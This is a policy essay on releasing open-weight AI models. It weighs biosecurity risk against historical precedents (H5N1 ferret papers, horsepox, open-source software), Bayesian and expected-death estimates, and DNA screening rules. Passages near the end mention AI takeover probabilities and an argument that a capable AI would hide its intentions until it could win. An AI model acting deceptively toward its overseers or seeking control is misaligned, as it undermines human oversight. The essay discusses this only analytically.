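Chilson and Whitehair told NTIA to begin from the "default position" that the benefits of open weights are significant compared with the risks, because that had been true of open-source software for decades. They cite a survey of more than a thousand commercial code bases, 96% of which contained open-source code, and an estimate that such software has created more than $8 trillion in value. Those figures show how useful open-source software is but provide little evidence about whether it is secure.

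The security argument for open-source software is that more people can look for faults. In *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) explain that independent researchers can examine the code and report flaws for developers to patch. Other programmers can repair an old program after its authors have lost interest. Trivedi and Meysenburg also point out that volunteers do much of this upkeep, and that open-source components improve security when somebody vets them rigorously.

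Two failures show why the vetting matters. Heartbleed, a flaw in the free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic, sat in public code for two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Then, on 29 March 2024, two days after the NTIA consultation closed, a Microsoft engineer named Andres Freund revealed a back door in a small compression tool used across the Linux operating system. A contributor had planted it after spending about two years winning the trust of the tool's volunteer maintainer. Freund had noticed that logins were taking half a second too long, and because the software was open, he could trace the delay to its cause without being part of the project. But that openness had also given the attacker a way in, and nobody reviewing the code had caught the change.

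Comparisons between open and closed software are rough because nobody can know how Linux would have turned out as a closed product, and because companies that keep their code private choose which flaws to disclose.

The argument applies only partly to AI models. Outsiders can look for faults in an open model, but, as Seger and colleagues argued, repairing a model is slower and less complete than patching a program. Biosecurity researchers also worry about models that can correctly explain why a virology experiment failed. Such a model is working as its developers intended, so wider inspection would not remove that skill.

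### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, raising fears of a pandemic far deadlier than ordinary influenza. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human infections, of which 340 (59%) were fatal. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* recounts that the virologist Peter Palese thought this rate was too high because mild cases never reached a hospital. Others defended a range of 30% to 80%. The ferret result mattered because the virus almost never passed between people. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, called the new strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

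The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals *Science* and *Nature* should publish the two papers. The board had no legal power over publication, but in December 2011 it recommended unanimously that the journals print the main findings and omit the details needed to repeat the work. Researchers with a legitimate need would get the full version, but no organization existed to run this kind of managed access.

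In January 2012 Fouchier and 38 colleagues, including Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the American team, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. In February the World Health Organization convened experts and advised full publication. The board met again on 29 and 30 March to review revised manuscripts and unpublished data and to hear a classified briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some clarifications.

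NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not let anyone misuse the work soon, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild, and worried that other countries would stop sharing data with the United States if it withheld such findings. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper did describe a virus with both properties. They doubted that existing surveillance could spot a pandemic strain before it had spread, so they expected any benefit to come late.

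The journals published both papers by June 2012. The research pause, planned for 60 days, lasted a year and ended in January 2013 after several countries had reviewed their rules. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" because no independent party had weighed the risks against the benefits, CIDRAP News reported in *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, wanted the research to continue but thought scientists had not tried hard enough to find a way to share the details only with people who needed them.

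Both sides in this dispute were already arguing about marginal risk. Kawaoka said the danger already existed in nature, since wild strains carried some of the mutations. Openness advocates make the same kind of argument when they say a chatbot's answers are already on the internet. The US government wrote a version of this argument into its 2013 rules for funding bird flu research, which allowed an experiment only if the resulting virus could also arise by natural evolution. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, considers this the most important of the seven conditions, because a virus that nature would never produce can cause an outbreak only if a laboratory makes it. The 2024 policy left that condition out.

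Nobody is publicly known to have misused the papers. By the calculation used earlier for epidemics, fourteen years without an incident are enough to rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly chance of misuse above about 19%. The journals published the papers in full, so nobody can know whether redacting them would have slowed useful work or prevented any harm.

### The 1918 virus and horsepox

Two other publications raised the same question but met less resistance. In 2005 American scientists rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, working from genetic material in preserved tissue. Critics feared that a terrorist could copy the work or that the virus might escape. The same advisory board, then newly formed, backed publication after a hurried review, and *Science* and *Nature* printed the papers that October. The editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, wrote that he would have published even against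 the board's advice unless the government had classified the paper. Officials restricted the virus itself, adding it to the list of agents that only registered laboratories may hold. In later animal experiments, modern influenza vaccines gave some protection against the 1918 virus.

In January 2018 the virologist David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported that they had built horsepox, a virus thought to be extinct in nature, from DNA ordered from a supplier. They wanted a better smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not a serious danger to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which health workers eradicated in the 1970s. Few young people have been vaccinated against smallpox. Critics said that the paper would help somebody recreate smallpox and that a safer vaccine already existed. A committee at the journal *PLOS ONE* weighed the risks and approved publication. The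 American rules on dangerous pathogen research did not apply, because a Canadian laboratory had done the work with a drug company's money.

No one is known to have recreated smallpox since the paper was published. That is weak evidence that publishing it was safe, because we can't tell whether would-be attackers have read it, tried and failed, or never thought of recreating the virus.

### Five features compared

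| Case | Can someone patch the flaw? | How fast can defenders respond? | Can anyone reverse the release? | Worst plausible harm | Physical point of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | Nothing to patch, since secrecy is the purpose | Slowly, by finding other sources of intelligence | No | An attack that intelligence would have stopped | None |
| Open-source software | Yes | Days, but some users never update | No | Widespread failure of computer systems | Almost none |
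| H5N1 papers | No | Months or more for a vaccine | No | A pandemic with a very high death rate | Laboratories, virus samples, DNA orders |
| 1918 virus | No | Faster, since existing vaccines may help | No | A pandemic, though many people have some immunity | Registered laboratories, DNA orders |
| Horsepox paper | No | Weeks or months, from smallpox vaccine stockpiles | No | The return of smallpox | DNA orders |
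| Open-weight model | Only in new versions | Depends on the misuse | No | Disputed, up to a pandemic | For biology, the same as for the virus papers |

Nobody could withdraw PGP, Linux or the bird flu papers after their release, and Meta could not withdraw Llama 2 either. Biosecurity researchers often stress that release is permanent, but permanence alone cannot justify restricting model weights, since it would also have justified restricting Linux. Permanence matters when the harm is very large and no one can repair it afterwards.

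Whether the open-source comparison is fair depends on what somebody does with the model. It is fair for hacking, because programmers can patch the holes that attackers find, but not for making a virus. The question of whether a model is more like a program or a pathogen therefore has no single answer, because people could use the same file for hacking or for making a virus.

Even in biology, a model is closer to a paper about a virus than to the virus. The file cannot infect anyone, and an attacker would still need a laboratory, materials and often a DNA supplier. This difference favors openness, though it comes from the biosecurity side's own cases. A government that checks DNA orders has a second chance to stop an attack after the weights are public, which officials who feared encryption did not have. How much that chance helps depends on how thorough the checks are.

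A model also differs from all five cases because it can answer questions. The ferret papers gave fixed instructions to readers who already knew virology, and a confused novice could not ask for help. The people who decided to publish in 2005, 2012 and 2018 could assume that few readers were able to use what they printed. That assumption is less safe for a model than for a printed paper, though it may hold for a while longer, since novices in the 2025 laboratory trial still mostly failed with a chatbot's help.

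*Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, applies the pathogen precedent directly to AI. It asks the White House to restrict public access to tools that could predict how deadly or contagious a pathogen would be, and to reconsider the open release of the best biological design tools. These tools, which mostly serve specialists, resemble the ferret papers more than chatbots do.

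### Does the analogy decide the answer?

The choice of analogy doesn't determine the conclusion, because people can look at the same case and still disagree about it. All 18 of the board's members read the same two manuscripts, heard the same briefings and had the same history of pathogen research to draw on, but they split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's manuscript. They disagreed about how soon somebody could misuse the paper and how soon anyone would benefit from it, and people now ask the same questions about AI models.

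A background in software does not always lead people to favor release. When the 1918 flu genome was published, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the programmer Bill Joy called its publication "extremely foolish" in the *New York Times*. Joy had written much of the version of Unix that Berkeley shared with other universities, and had co-founded Sun Microsystems. He knew the case for sharing code well and thought it did not extend to a virus. In the 2024 consultation, the Johns Hopkins center considered the kind of export control that had failed against encryption and concluded that the government should still have one ready.

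The outcomes also conflict with the lessons each side draws from its own cases. Scientists and journals eventually published all three virus papers, so a biosecurity researcher who relied only on precedent would have to favor release. The American government controlled encryption for half a century before giving up, a longer and more effective restriction than anyone has proposed for model weights.

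The analogies probably affect which dangers people notice. Kehl and colleagues cite one estimate that American companies stood to lose $35 billion to $95 billion in business over five years, and they see excessive government restriction as the main danger. Osterholm, thinking about a virus, said, "All we have to do is be wrong once." Someone who has absorbed one of those lessons will tend to look for the same mistake in AI policy. But people can check whether the lesson fits by asking whether defenders could repair the harm and how large it might be. Both sides of the AI debate mostly accept that no patch exists for biological misuse. They still disagree about how likely a novice with an open model is to cause such harm, and they can't settle that from the old cases.

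## How the same evidence can justify opposite decisions

Most controlled studies of AI and biological weapons have been small, and several found no clear effect. Two careful people can read such a study correctly and still disagree about the danger because they started with different beliefs. Even if they agree about the danger, they can make opposite choices because they disagree about which mistake would be worse.

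### How little a weak study changes

Suppose a study has a 95% chance of finding no effect if chatbots give no real help, and a 70% chance if they help a great deal. These figures are invented but realistic, since the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had a 64% chance of missing a doubling in novices' odds of success. Two people read that the study found no effect. Before reading it, one thought there was a 10% chance that chatbots help a great deal, and the other thought there was a 60% chance.

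Bayes's rule gives the belief each reader should hold after seeing the result. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the first reader expects chatbots to help a great deal in 100, and the study misses the effect in 70 of those. Chatbots don't help in the other 900, and the study reports no effect in 855 of those. The study therefore reports no effect in 925 worlds, and chatbots help a great deal in 70 of them, or 7.6%. For the second reader, the study reports no effect in 800 worlds, and chatbots help a great deal in 420 of them, or 52.5%.

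Both readers updated correctly, but the gap between them shrank only from 50 points to 45. It would take ten independent studies of this kind, all finding nothing, to make the second reader as doubtful as the first was after one.

A positive result would have changed both readers' estimates much more. The study finds an effect 30% of the time if there is a large one and 5% of the time if there is none, so a positive result is six times as likely if chatbots help. It would raise the first reader's estimate from 10% to 40% and the second's from 60% to 90%. A null result would also change their estimates more if the study were better at detecting large effects. If it missed them only 10% of the time, a null result would lower the second reader's estimate from 60% to about 14%.

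### Where the starting beliefs come from

The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with the same beliefs, and who know each other's conclusions, can't go on disagreeing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a philosophy paper on decisions that any member of a group can make alone, notes that the theorem is hard to apply because people rarely start with the same beliefs and often can't share what they know. Both problems affect this dispute. Some biosecurity researchers, for example, hold evidence that they consider too dangerous to publish.

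A rival account is that people's values determine which risks they believe in. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, showed members of the public a scientist with elite credentials and varied the scientist's position on climate change, nuclear waste or concealed guns. People were much more likely to call the scientist an expert when the position fit their values. When the scientist described the evidence on climate change as unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 percentage points less likely than individualists to consider the scientist an expert.

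In the debate over open weights, someone who dislikes gatekeepers might doubt experts who recommend restricting access, and someone who has worked under safety rules might trust those experts too readily. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a finding that individualists tend to view AI more favorably.

In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong found a pattern that seems to contradict this account. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, then compared optimists with pessimists to see where they disagreed. On existential risk, claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the underlying disagreements. Beliefs about cause and effect accounted for 40% of the disagreements, forecasts for 26% and values for 11%. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the safety researcher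 Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

The 2024 consultation on open weights looks similar. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted the null results for 2023 chatbots and adopted the openness advocates' test of marginal risk, but its forecast differed from theirs.

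But this evidence doesn't refute Kahan's theory that values shape beliefs about risk, because a clash of values could appear as a clash of forecasts. Koçak and colleagues studied what speakers said and make no claim about why they believed it. The speakers were also podcast guests, mostly talking about AI in general. A fairer test would give both communities the same trial report, attribute it to a biosecurity center in half the copies and to an openness group in the other half, and ask how convincing it was. If the attribution made no difference, the cultural account would be much weaker here.

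### Estimating the deaths that release would add

Even a settled belief about uplift doesn't decide whether to publish a model's weights. A rough estimate of the yearly deaths that publication would add multiplies four numbers:

added deaths per year = *p* × (*m* − 1) × *o* × *D*

Here *p* is the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack without help from AI, and *m* is how many times more likely AI makes it. Subtracting one from *m* leaves only the increase. The share of that increase that happens because the weights are open is *o*. If *o* is 0.1, nine-tenths of the added danger would exist even if the weights were closed, for instance because attackers can trick closed models. *D* is the number of deaths per attack.

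Two sets of illustrative inputs give very different answers.

| Input | Low case | High case | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, yearly chance without AI | 0.01% | 0.3% | 30 |
| *m*, multiplier from AI | 1.2 | 5 | 20, after subtracting one |
| *o*, share due to openness | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| *D*, deaths per attack | 1 million | 10 million | 10 |
| Added deaths per year | 2 | 60,000 | 30,000 |

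The gap is enormous because four moderate disagreements multiply. Changing only *p* in the low case gives 60 deaths a year, and changing only *o* gives 10. Two people can therefore feel that they differ only slightly on each point and be astonished by each other's conclusion.

A reader who thinks the low case is 90% likely and the high case 10% likely should expect about 6,000 deaths a year, almost all of them from the high case. Biosecurity researchers can therefore argue that a sceptic has to be extremely confident in the low case to ignore the risk. An openness advocate can answer that anybody can make up a case with a large enough *D*, and that letting such cases decide policy would have stopped many useful technologies. That is a good answer to an arbitrary scenario, but it is weaker here because specialists and experienced forecasters gave probabilities in this range and natural pandemics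 have killed more than 10 million people.

### Which inputs the evidence narrows

Researchers have done the most work on *m*. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uplift studies are probably so common because nobody has reliable estimates of how likely these rare catastrophes are. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) has the same imbalance. It defines risk as the number of attacks a year times the chance that an attack succeeds times the harm from a successful attack, but for biology it develops only the chance of success and gives no values for the other two.

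The best trial is still consistent with both values of *m* in the table. Hong and colleagues' results were compatible with chatbots multiplying a novice's chance of success by anything up to 2.6. AI might also encourage more people to try, and Righetti assumed in his model that it would double the number of attempts. *m* would be 5 if the chance of success were multiplied by 2.5 and attempts doubled, but 1.2 if the chance of success rose by 20% and attempts stayed the same. The trial makes some much larger values unlikely for 2025 models, unless AI greatly increases the number of attempts.

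Looking at an attack step by step narrows the range of *m* a little more. If every step has to succeed, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of the separate steps, so improving one step raises the chance of finishing by the same factor. In Hong's trial, 55% of the novices without chatbots managed to grow cells. Because success can't exceed 100%, even a perfect tutor could have improved that step by a factor of only 1.8. A step at which only 5% succeed leaves room for a twentyfold gain. We would therefore learn more about the possible size of *m* from an experiment on the hardest step than from another on a step that novices already manage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also warns that laboratory automation could turn physical obstacles into information problems, which AI can help with.

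There is almost no direct evidence about *o*, the added risk of open models over closed ones. Casper and colleagues list it among the things nobody knows, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) criticizes most evaluations for still not comparing models systematically with existing tools. The added risk rises as companies get better at protecting closed models and falls when a rival publishes an equally capable model. If a Chinese company will match an American model with a published one in three months, withholding the American model prevents at most three months of its added risk.

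The record of attacks rules out only values of *p* above about 6% a year, far higher than the value in either column. Righetti's reviewers typically considered anything from 0.01% to 1% plausible without AI. *D* depends on a kind of attack that has never happened, so neither the experiments nor the attack statistics can narrow its range much.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests a way to work with these disagreements. Experts first estimate the risk without AI, then judge how a given test score would change each factor in that risk. A computer draws random values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times to produce a spread of possible outcomes instead of one number. The method makes the disagreements visible but can't shrink them, because the ranges still come from experts' judgment.

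### Setting the benefits against the deaths

If each life is valued at $10 million, the low case costs $20 million a year and the high case $600 billion. Almost any plausible benefit from open models would outweigh the low-case cost, but hardly any estimate of the benefits is as large as the high-case cost.

For scale, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites an estimate that €1 billion invested in open-source software in the European Union in 2018 yielded between €65 billion and €95 billion. It suggests open models might have a similar effect. A benefit of that size would far exceed the low case and fall well short of the high one.

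Anyone counting the benefits has to compare them, like the harm in *o*, with what would happen if the model existed only as a paid service. A company that wants a cheap chatbot might lose little, while a hospital that can't send patients' records to an outside server might lose everything the model offered. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of NTIA's 2024 report, also lists two other losses in its summary of the case against restrictions: slower research into safety and bias, and the chance that investment and talented people would move to countries with looser rules.

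Both communities say they want this weighing done. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which treats AI as a national security problem, asks for "rigorous cost-benefit analysis" instead of a standing commitment to publish weights. Yet it concludes that releasing a model able to create weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. That condition assumes a very high *m*, and few openness advocates would defend releasing such a model. The hard cases are models that might raise the risk somewhat.

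### Choosing which mistake to avoid

A government can mistakenly restrict a harmless model or allow the release of a dangerous one. The first mistake causes a loss *B*, and the second causes a loss *H*. If *q* is the chance that the model is dangerous, restriction has the lower expected loss when *q* × *H* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *B*, that is, when *q* is above *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, restriction is the better choice when the chance of danger is above 10%. Of the two readers of the null study, the one who now puts that chance at 7.6% would release the model, and the one who puts it at 52.5% would restrict it. If a dangerous release is nineteen times as bad, the threshold drops to 5% and both would restrict. If a needless restriction is twice as bad as a dangerous release, the threshold rises to 67% and both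 would release. A burden of proof roughly sets this threshold, high if restriction requires proof of harm and low if release requires proof of safety.

The main argument for setting the threshold low is that a government can later allow a release it has delayed, but cannot undo one. Suppose a year's delay would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, and would do a tenth as much harm as a lasting restriction. In the nine-to-one example, waiting is the better choice whenever *q* is above about 1.1%. The reader at 7.6%, who would have published rather than restrict the model for good, should therefore wait.

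The advantage of waiting disappears if nobody learns anything useful during the year. Another weak study that found no effect would take the first reader from 7.6% to 5.7%, still below the 10% line, and everyone would have lost a year's benefits. The loss is also permanent for a patient who would have lived if a treatment had been found a year earlier. A request for delay is much stronger if it includes a plan for a trial large enough to change somebody's mind.

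Delay also works only if everyone waits, the problem that gives *The Unilateralist's Curse* its name. If ten developers each hold a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90% chance of judging it correctly, the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. In practice, the least cautious developer sets the burden of proof, however careful the others are.

### The case for each burden

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for regulating AI, draws on New Zealand's attempt to reopen its case against French nuclear tests at the International Court of Justice. Judge Christopher Weeramantry wrote that when damage might be irreversible, the burden should shift to the party creating the threat, because that party may hold most of the information. AI developers do know more than anyone else about an unreleased model, but publishing its weights lets outsiders examine it. Weeramantry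 was also dissenting, so the court did not adopt his reasoning in that decision. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* would also keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their possible harms, a standard that probably no large model could meet.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes a more workable version, in which developers show that their risks stay below limits set by a regulator, much as nuclear power operators do. Their evidence would cover the model's behavior, internal workings and training. For biology, a regulator would still have to choose a limit, and the risk estimate compared with it could be 2 deaths or 60,000.

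Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before regulating makes governments neglect some kinds of risk. They note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They propose that governments first require companies and researchers to produce the evidence. The history is a fair warning about motives, but there is an important difference in the available evidence. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already linked smoking to lung cancer using records of people who had died, whereas no such records exist for AI-assisted biological attacks.

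In the July 2026 letter, Microsoft and other companies tied protections to demonstrated harms, which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. This rule lets a government learn from small losses when the harm is fraud or hacking, but the first demonstration of a pandemic risk could be the pandemic itself.

American free speech law may impose a similar burden whatever policymakers prefer, as the Center for Democracy & Technology argued in the 2024 consultation. NTIA also cited the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who denies any general First Amendment right to distribute weights. No court ruling on weights has settled the question.

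The insurance that Gopal and colleagues proposed would avoid setting a burden in advance, since developers could publish whenever they could afford the premium. But to set the premium, an insurer would have to estimate the same four inputs, so actuaries would have the argument instead of regulators. At $10 million a life, the low case implies a premium of about $20 million a year, which a large company could pay, and the high case implies $600 billion, which nobody could.

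### Small risks that add up

Wallace and colleagues warned about the build-up of small risks, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls a "boiling frog" scenario. If each new model makes an attack 10% more likely than the last one did, the increase looks tolerable every time, but after 24 releases an attack is almost ten times as likely as at the start.

The 2025 report proposes first setting a tolerable level of risk, then comparing every release with it. NTIA had left that task for later.

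Openness advocates usually reply that defenses improve too. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analyzed, LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. The 2025 report accepts that better defenses could keep marginal risk low while models advance. If each new model made attacks 10% more likely to succeed and defenders then cut that likelihood by 10%, the danger would slowly fall. If defenders cut it by only 5%, the danger would almost triple over 24 releases.

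So the reply depends on how fast defenders can act, which differs between fields. The UK AI Security Institute describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed systems to fix weaknesses before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards. Semafor reported in August 2026 that the institute put this gap at four to seven months for hacking. Half a year is long enough to patch a lot of software but far too short to develop a vaccine and distribute it worldwide. A government could still check more DNA orders or buy more protective equipment in that time.

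Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, whose tests supported the release of gpt-oss, expected that even small open models could reach the company's "High" danger level if progress continued. They wrote that safe releases would then probably require new methods, including ways to stop users from retraining a model for certain tasks, as well as more spending on society's resilience to biological threats.

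### Worry without a call for restriction

A high estimate of the danger doesn't always lead to support for restrictions. In 2025, one AI safety writer, who worries most about AI taking control from humans, estimated that openly releasing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if such models stayed closed and well guarded.

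Most of those deaths came from a small chance of a pandemic like covid, which the writer estimated killed around 30 million people. The writer thought release would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths, so the larger total requires a higher chance or some probability of something much worse. The writer put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary benefits of openness were that large.

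The writer nevertheless judged that release would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use open models to study how to keep AI under control, and the public would see sooner what AI can do. The writer put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and the expected deaths from AI at about a fifth of humanity, or some 1.6 billion people. The added deaths would total a million over ten years, so open models would only have to reduce the larger toll by about one part in 1,600 to offset them.

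The conclusion depends almost entirely on the takeover estimate. If the chance of existential catastrophe is 0.12%, as the sceptics estimated in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise, the expected toll is under 10 million, and open models would have to prevent about a tenth of it to justify their release. A critic pointed out that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could preserve much of the research benefit by publishing the small models and keeping the largest closed for longer. The writer called the deaths "a large tax in blood" and was unsure enough not to campaign for release, but thought people worried about takeover should not use their influence to campaign against release.

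Scott Alexander reached a similar political position for a different reason. In Astral Codex Ten, he argued that the public hates preparing for disasters and overreacts once one begins. Campaigning for early action therefore uses up a lot of influence, and is worth it only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. Alexander thought an AI takeover met that condition, since a clever system would hide its intentions until it could win. He thought hacking did not meet it, and bioterrorism probably did not either. He expected that an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people would be enough to make the government ban open models. Until then, he would state the prediction openly and let openness advocates try to prove it wrong.

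The proposal is politically shrewd, but it works only if the small attack comes first. Alexander concedes that AI could improve too quickly for that to happen, and historical rates support this worry. There has been about one bioterrorism incident a year, and roughly one in 42 has been deadly. At that rate, the chance of a deadly incident in any six months is about 1%. Even if AI made attempts ten times as common and each twice as likely to kill, the chance would be about 20%.

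Alexander expected hacking to alarm the public first, which would help if a government's response also covered biology. But a ban passed after the first attack would apply only to later models. The attacker's model and every open model published before the ban would stay available, so the warning would be useful only if those models were still too weak to help someone cause an epidemic.

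## Measures that both sides accept, and where agreement stops

Restricting model weights is one way to make a biological attack harder. Governments can also act on the specialized data, biological design tools and DNA from suppliers that an attacker might need. Some people who disagree about open weights have signed the same letter about DNA.

### What each side asked for in 2025

In February 2025, weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, the White House asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should contain. It later published 10,068 comments, according to the Open Source Initiative, which submitted one of them.

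In *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked the government to test AI models for biological dangers, invest in data and computing, train people in both AI and biology, and keep the 2024 rules on nucleic acid synthesis screening. The Center did not repeat its call from a year earlier to keep export controls on dangerous weights ready. Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby thought the leading models could not yet lead to large-scale biological harm, and they advised against rules meant to eliminate every risk. They argued that government tests should concentrate on abilities that could lead to a pandemic, because nobody can test a model for everything.

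NTI put DNA synthesis screening first. In *Public Comment*, Carter and Teran called synthesis a "key bottleneck" between a digital design and a living thing. They also wanted more research on safeguards for biological design tools and for AI agents that work in laboratories, but they did not mention open weights.

The openness advocates said almost nothing about biology. Hugging Face (2025) described AI systems as "first and foremost digital information systems" and wanted to secure them with methods from open-source software. Meta warned that export controls on open models would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standard. Its submission did not contain the word "safety", according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Mozilla opposed restrictions on models in general and preferred "more targeted and precise interventions for AI harms", but MLex's *Mozilla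 calls for strong federal AI rules, open-source investment* (2025) quotes its request for "well-designed regulation".

Both sides also made some of the same requests. The Johns Hopkins center, Hugging Face and Mozilla all asked the government to expand the National AI Research Resource, a program that gives researchers computing power they could not otherwise afford.

The biosecurity organizations may have left out restrictions on model weights because they no longer wanted them, or because they knew they would not get them. Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Organizations that want influence will ask for what officials might grant. Even Anthropic, which told the White House that DeepSeek R1 had answered most questions about biological weapons, asked only for more government capacity to test such models.

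### What the Action Plan adopted

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave both communities much of what they had asked for, with one section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" and another "Invest in Biosecurity". According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the biosecurity section called for every institution with federal research funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. It also called for enforcement, because suppliers had previously only had to declare that they complied. Officials were to help suppliers share information about suspicious customers, since no company can see what a customer orders elsewhere.

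The plan also directed the government to test leading models for national security risks, including biological ones. The same administration could therefore both encourage companies to publish weights and require checks on the DNA that a user of those weights might order.

### Screening gets penalties

Large DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, when they formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The government released its first framework with a funding condition in April 2024, but suppliers were unsure whether it still applied after Trump revoked Biden's executive order. In May 2025 a new executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes. The replacement was due that August but came 15 months late.

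Leaders from both communities asked Congress to mandate screening and recordkeeping for nucleic acid synthesis in a letter of 4 June 2026, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, co-organized it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. So did Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, NTI's president Christine Wormuth, and Kevin Esvelt, who co-founded SecureBio. Signatories who have argued for open models include Sayash Kapoor, Nathan Lambert, and Aviya Skowron, EleutherAI's head of policy.

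The signatories asked Congress to require suppliers to check each order and customer and to keep records, so that investigators could trace a threat that slipped through. The rules would also cover makers of the machines that produce DNA. The signatories conceded that evidence about AI's current contribution to biological threats was "genuinely mixed", and said support for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI.

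Ben Brooks, a Harvard affiliate who signed the letter, wrote about "unusual bedfellows" in Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). Josh Wentzel, a fellow at the Foundation, told Fortune (2026) that the measure was "noncontroversial".

The White House issued its new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA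 in a laboratory must not run any job that a verified screener has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

The rules do not cover buyers who use only private money, so a supplier that serves only those buyers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier. Both chambers had bipartisan bills in November, but neither bill had become law. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements there, though an opinion article in The Scientist argues that customers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep selling in the United States. Britain,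 the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own measures.

Quartz (2026) reports that opponents of mandatory screening say it is hard to determine which sequences suppliers should flag. Under the new policy, NIST will maintain the list of those sequences, but AI may make that harder. NIST has warned that current screening tools could miss new sequences designed by AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

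Gaps in DNA synthesis screening affect the argument over model weights. If screening worked perfectly, a novice with an open model would still struggle to obtain the DNA, and closing the model would add little protection. The more dangerous orders screening misses, the more the model's availability matters. Two people who both support screening can still disagree about releasing weights because one expects screening to stop most attackers and the other does not.

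### Who pays for screening

Most of the signatories gave up nothing by supporting the letter. Screening doesn't restrict what an AI company may build or stop anyone from publishing weights. The large DNA suppliers already pay for screening, so a mandate would impose the same cost on competitors that skip it. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, among the risks that lawmakers need to manage.

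The public cost also seems modest. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect a similar result for the United States. Such a figure must assume some chance of an attack. If the benefits are proportional to that chance, screening does not pay for itself when the true chance is below about 29% of the assumed one.

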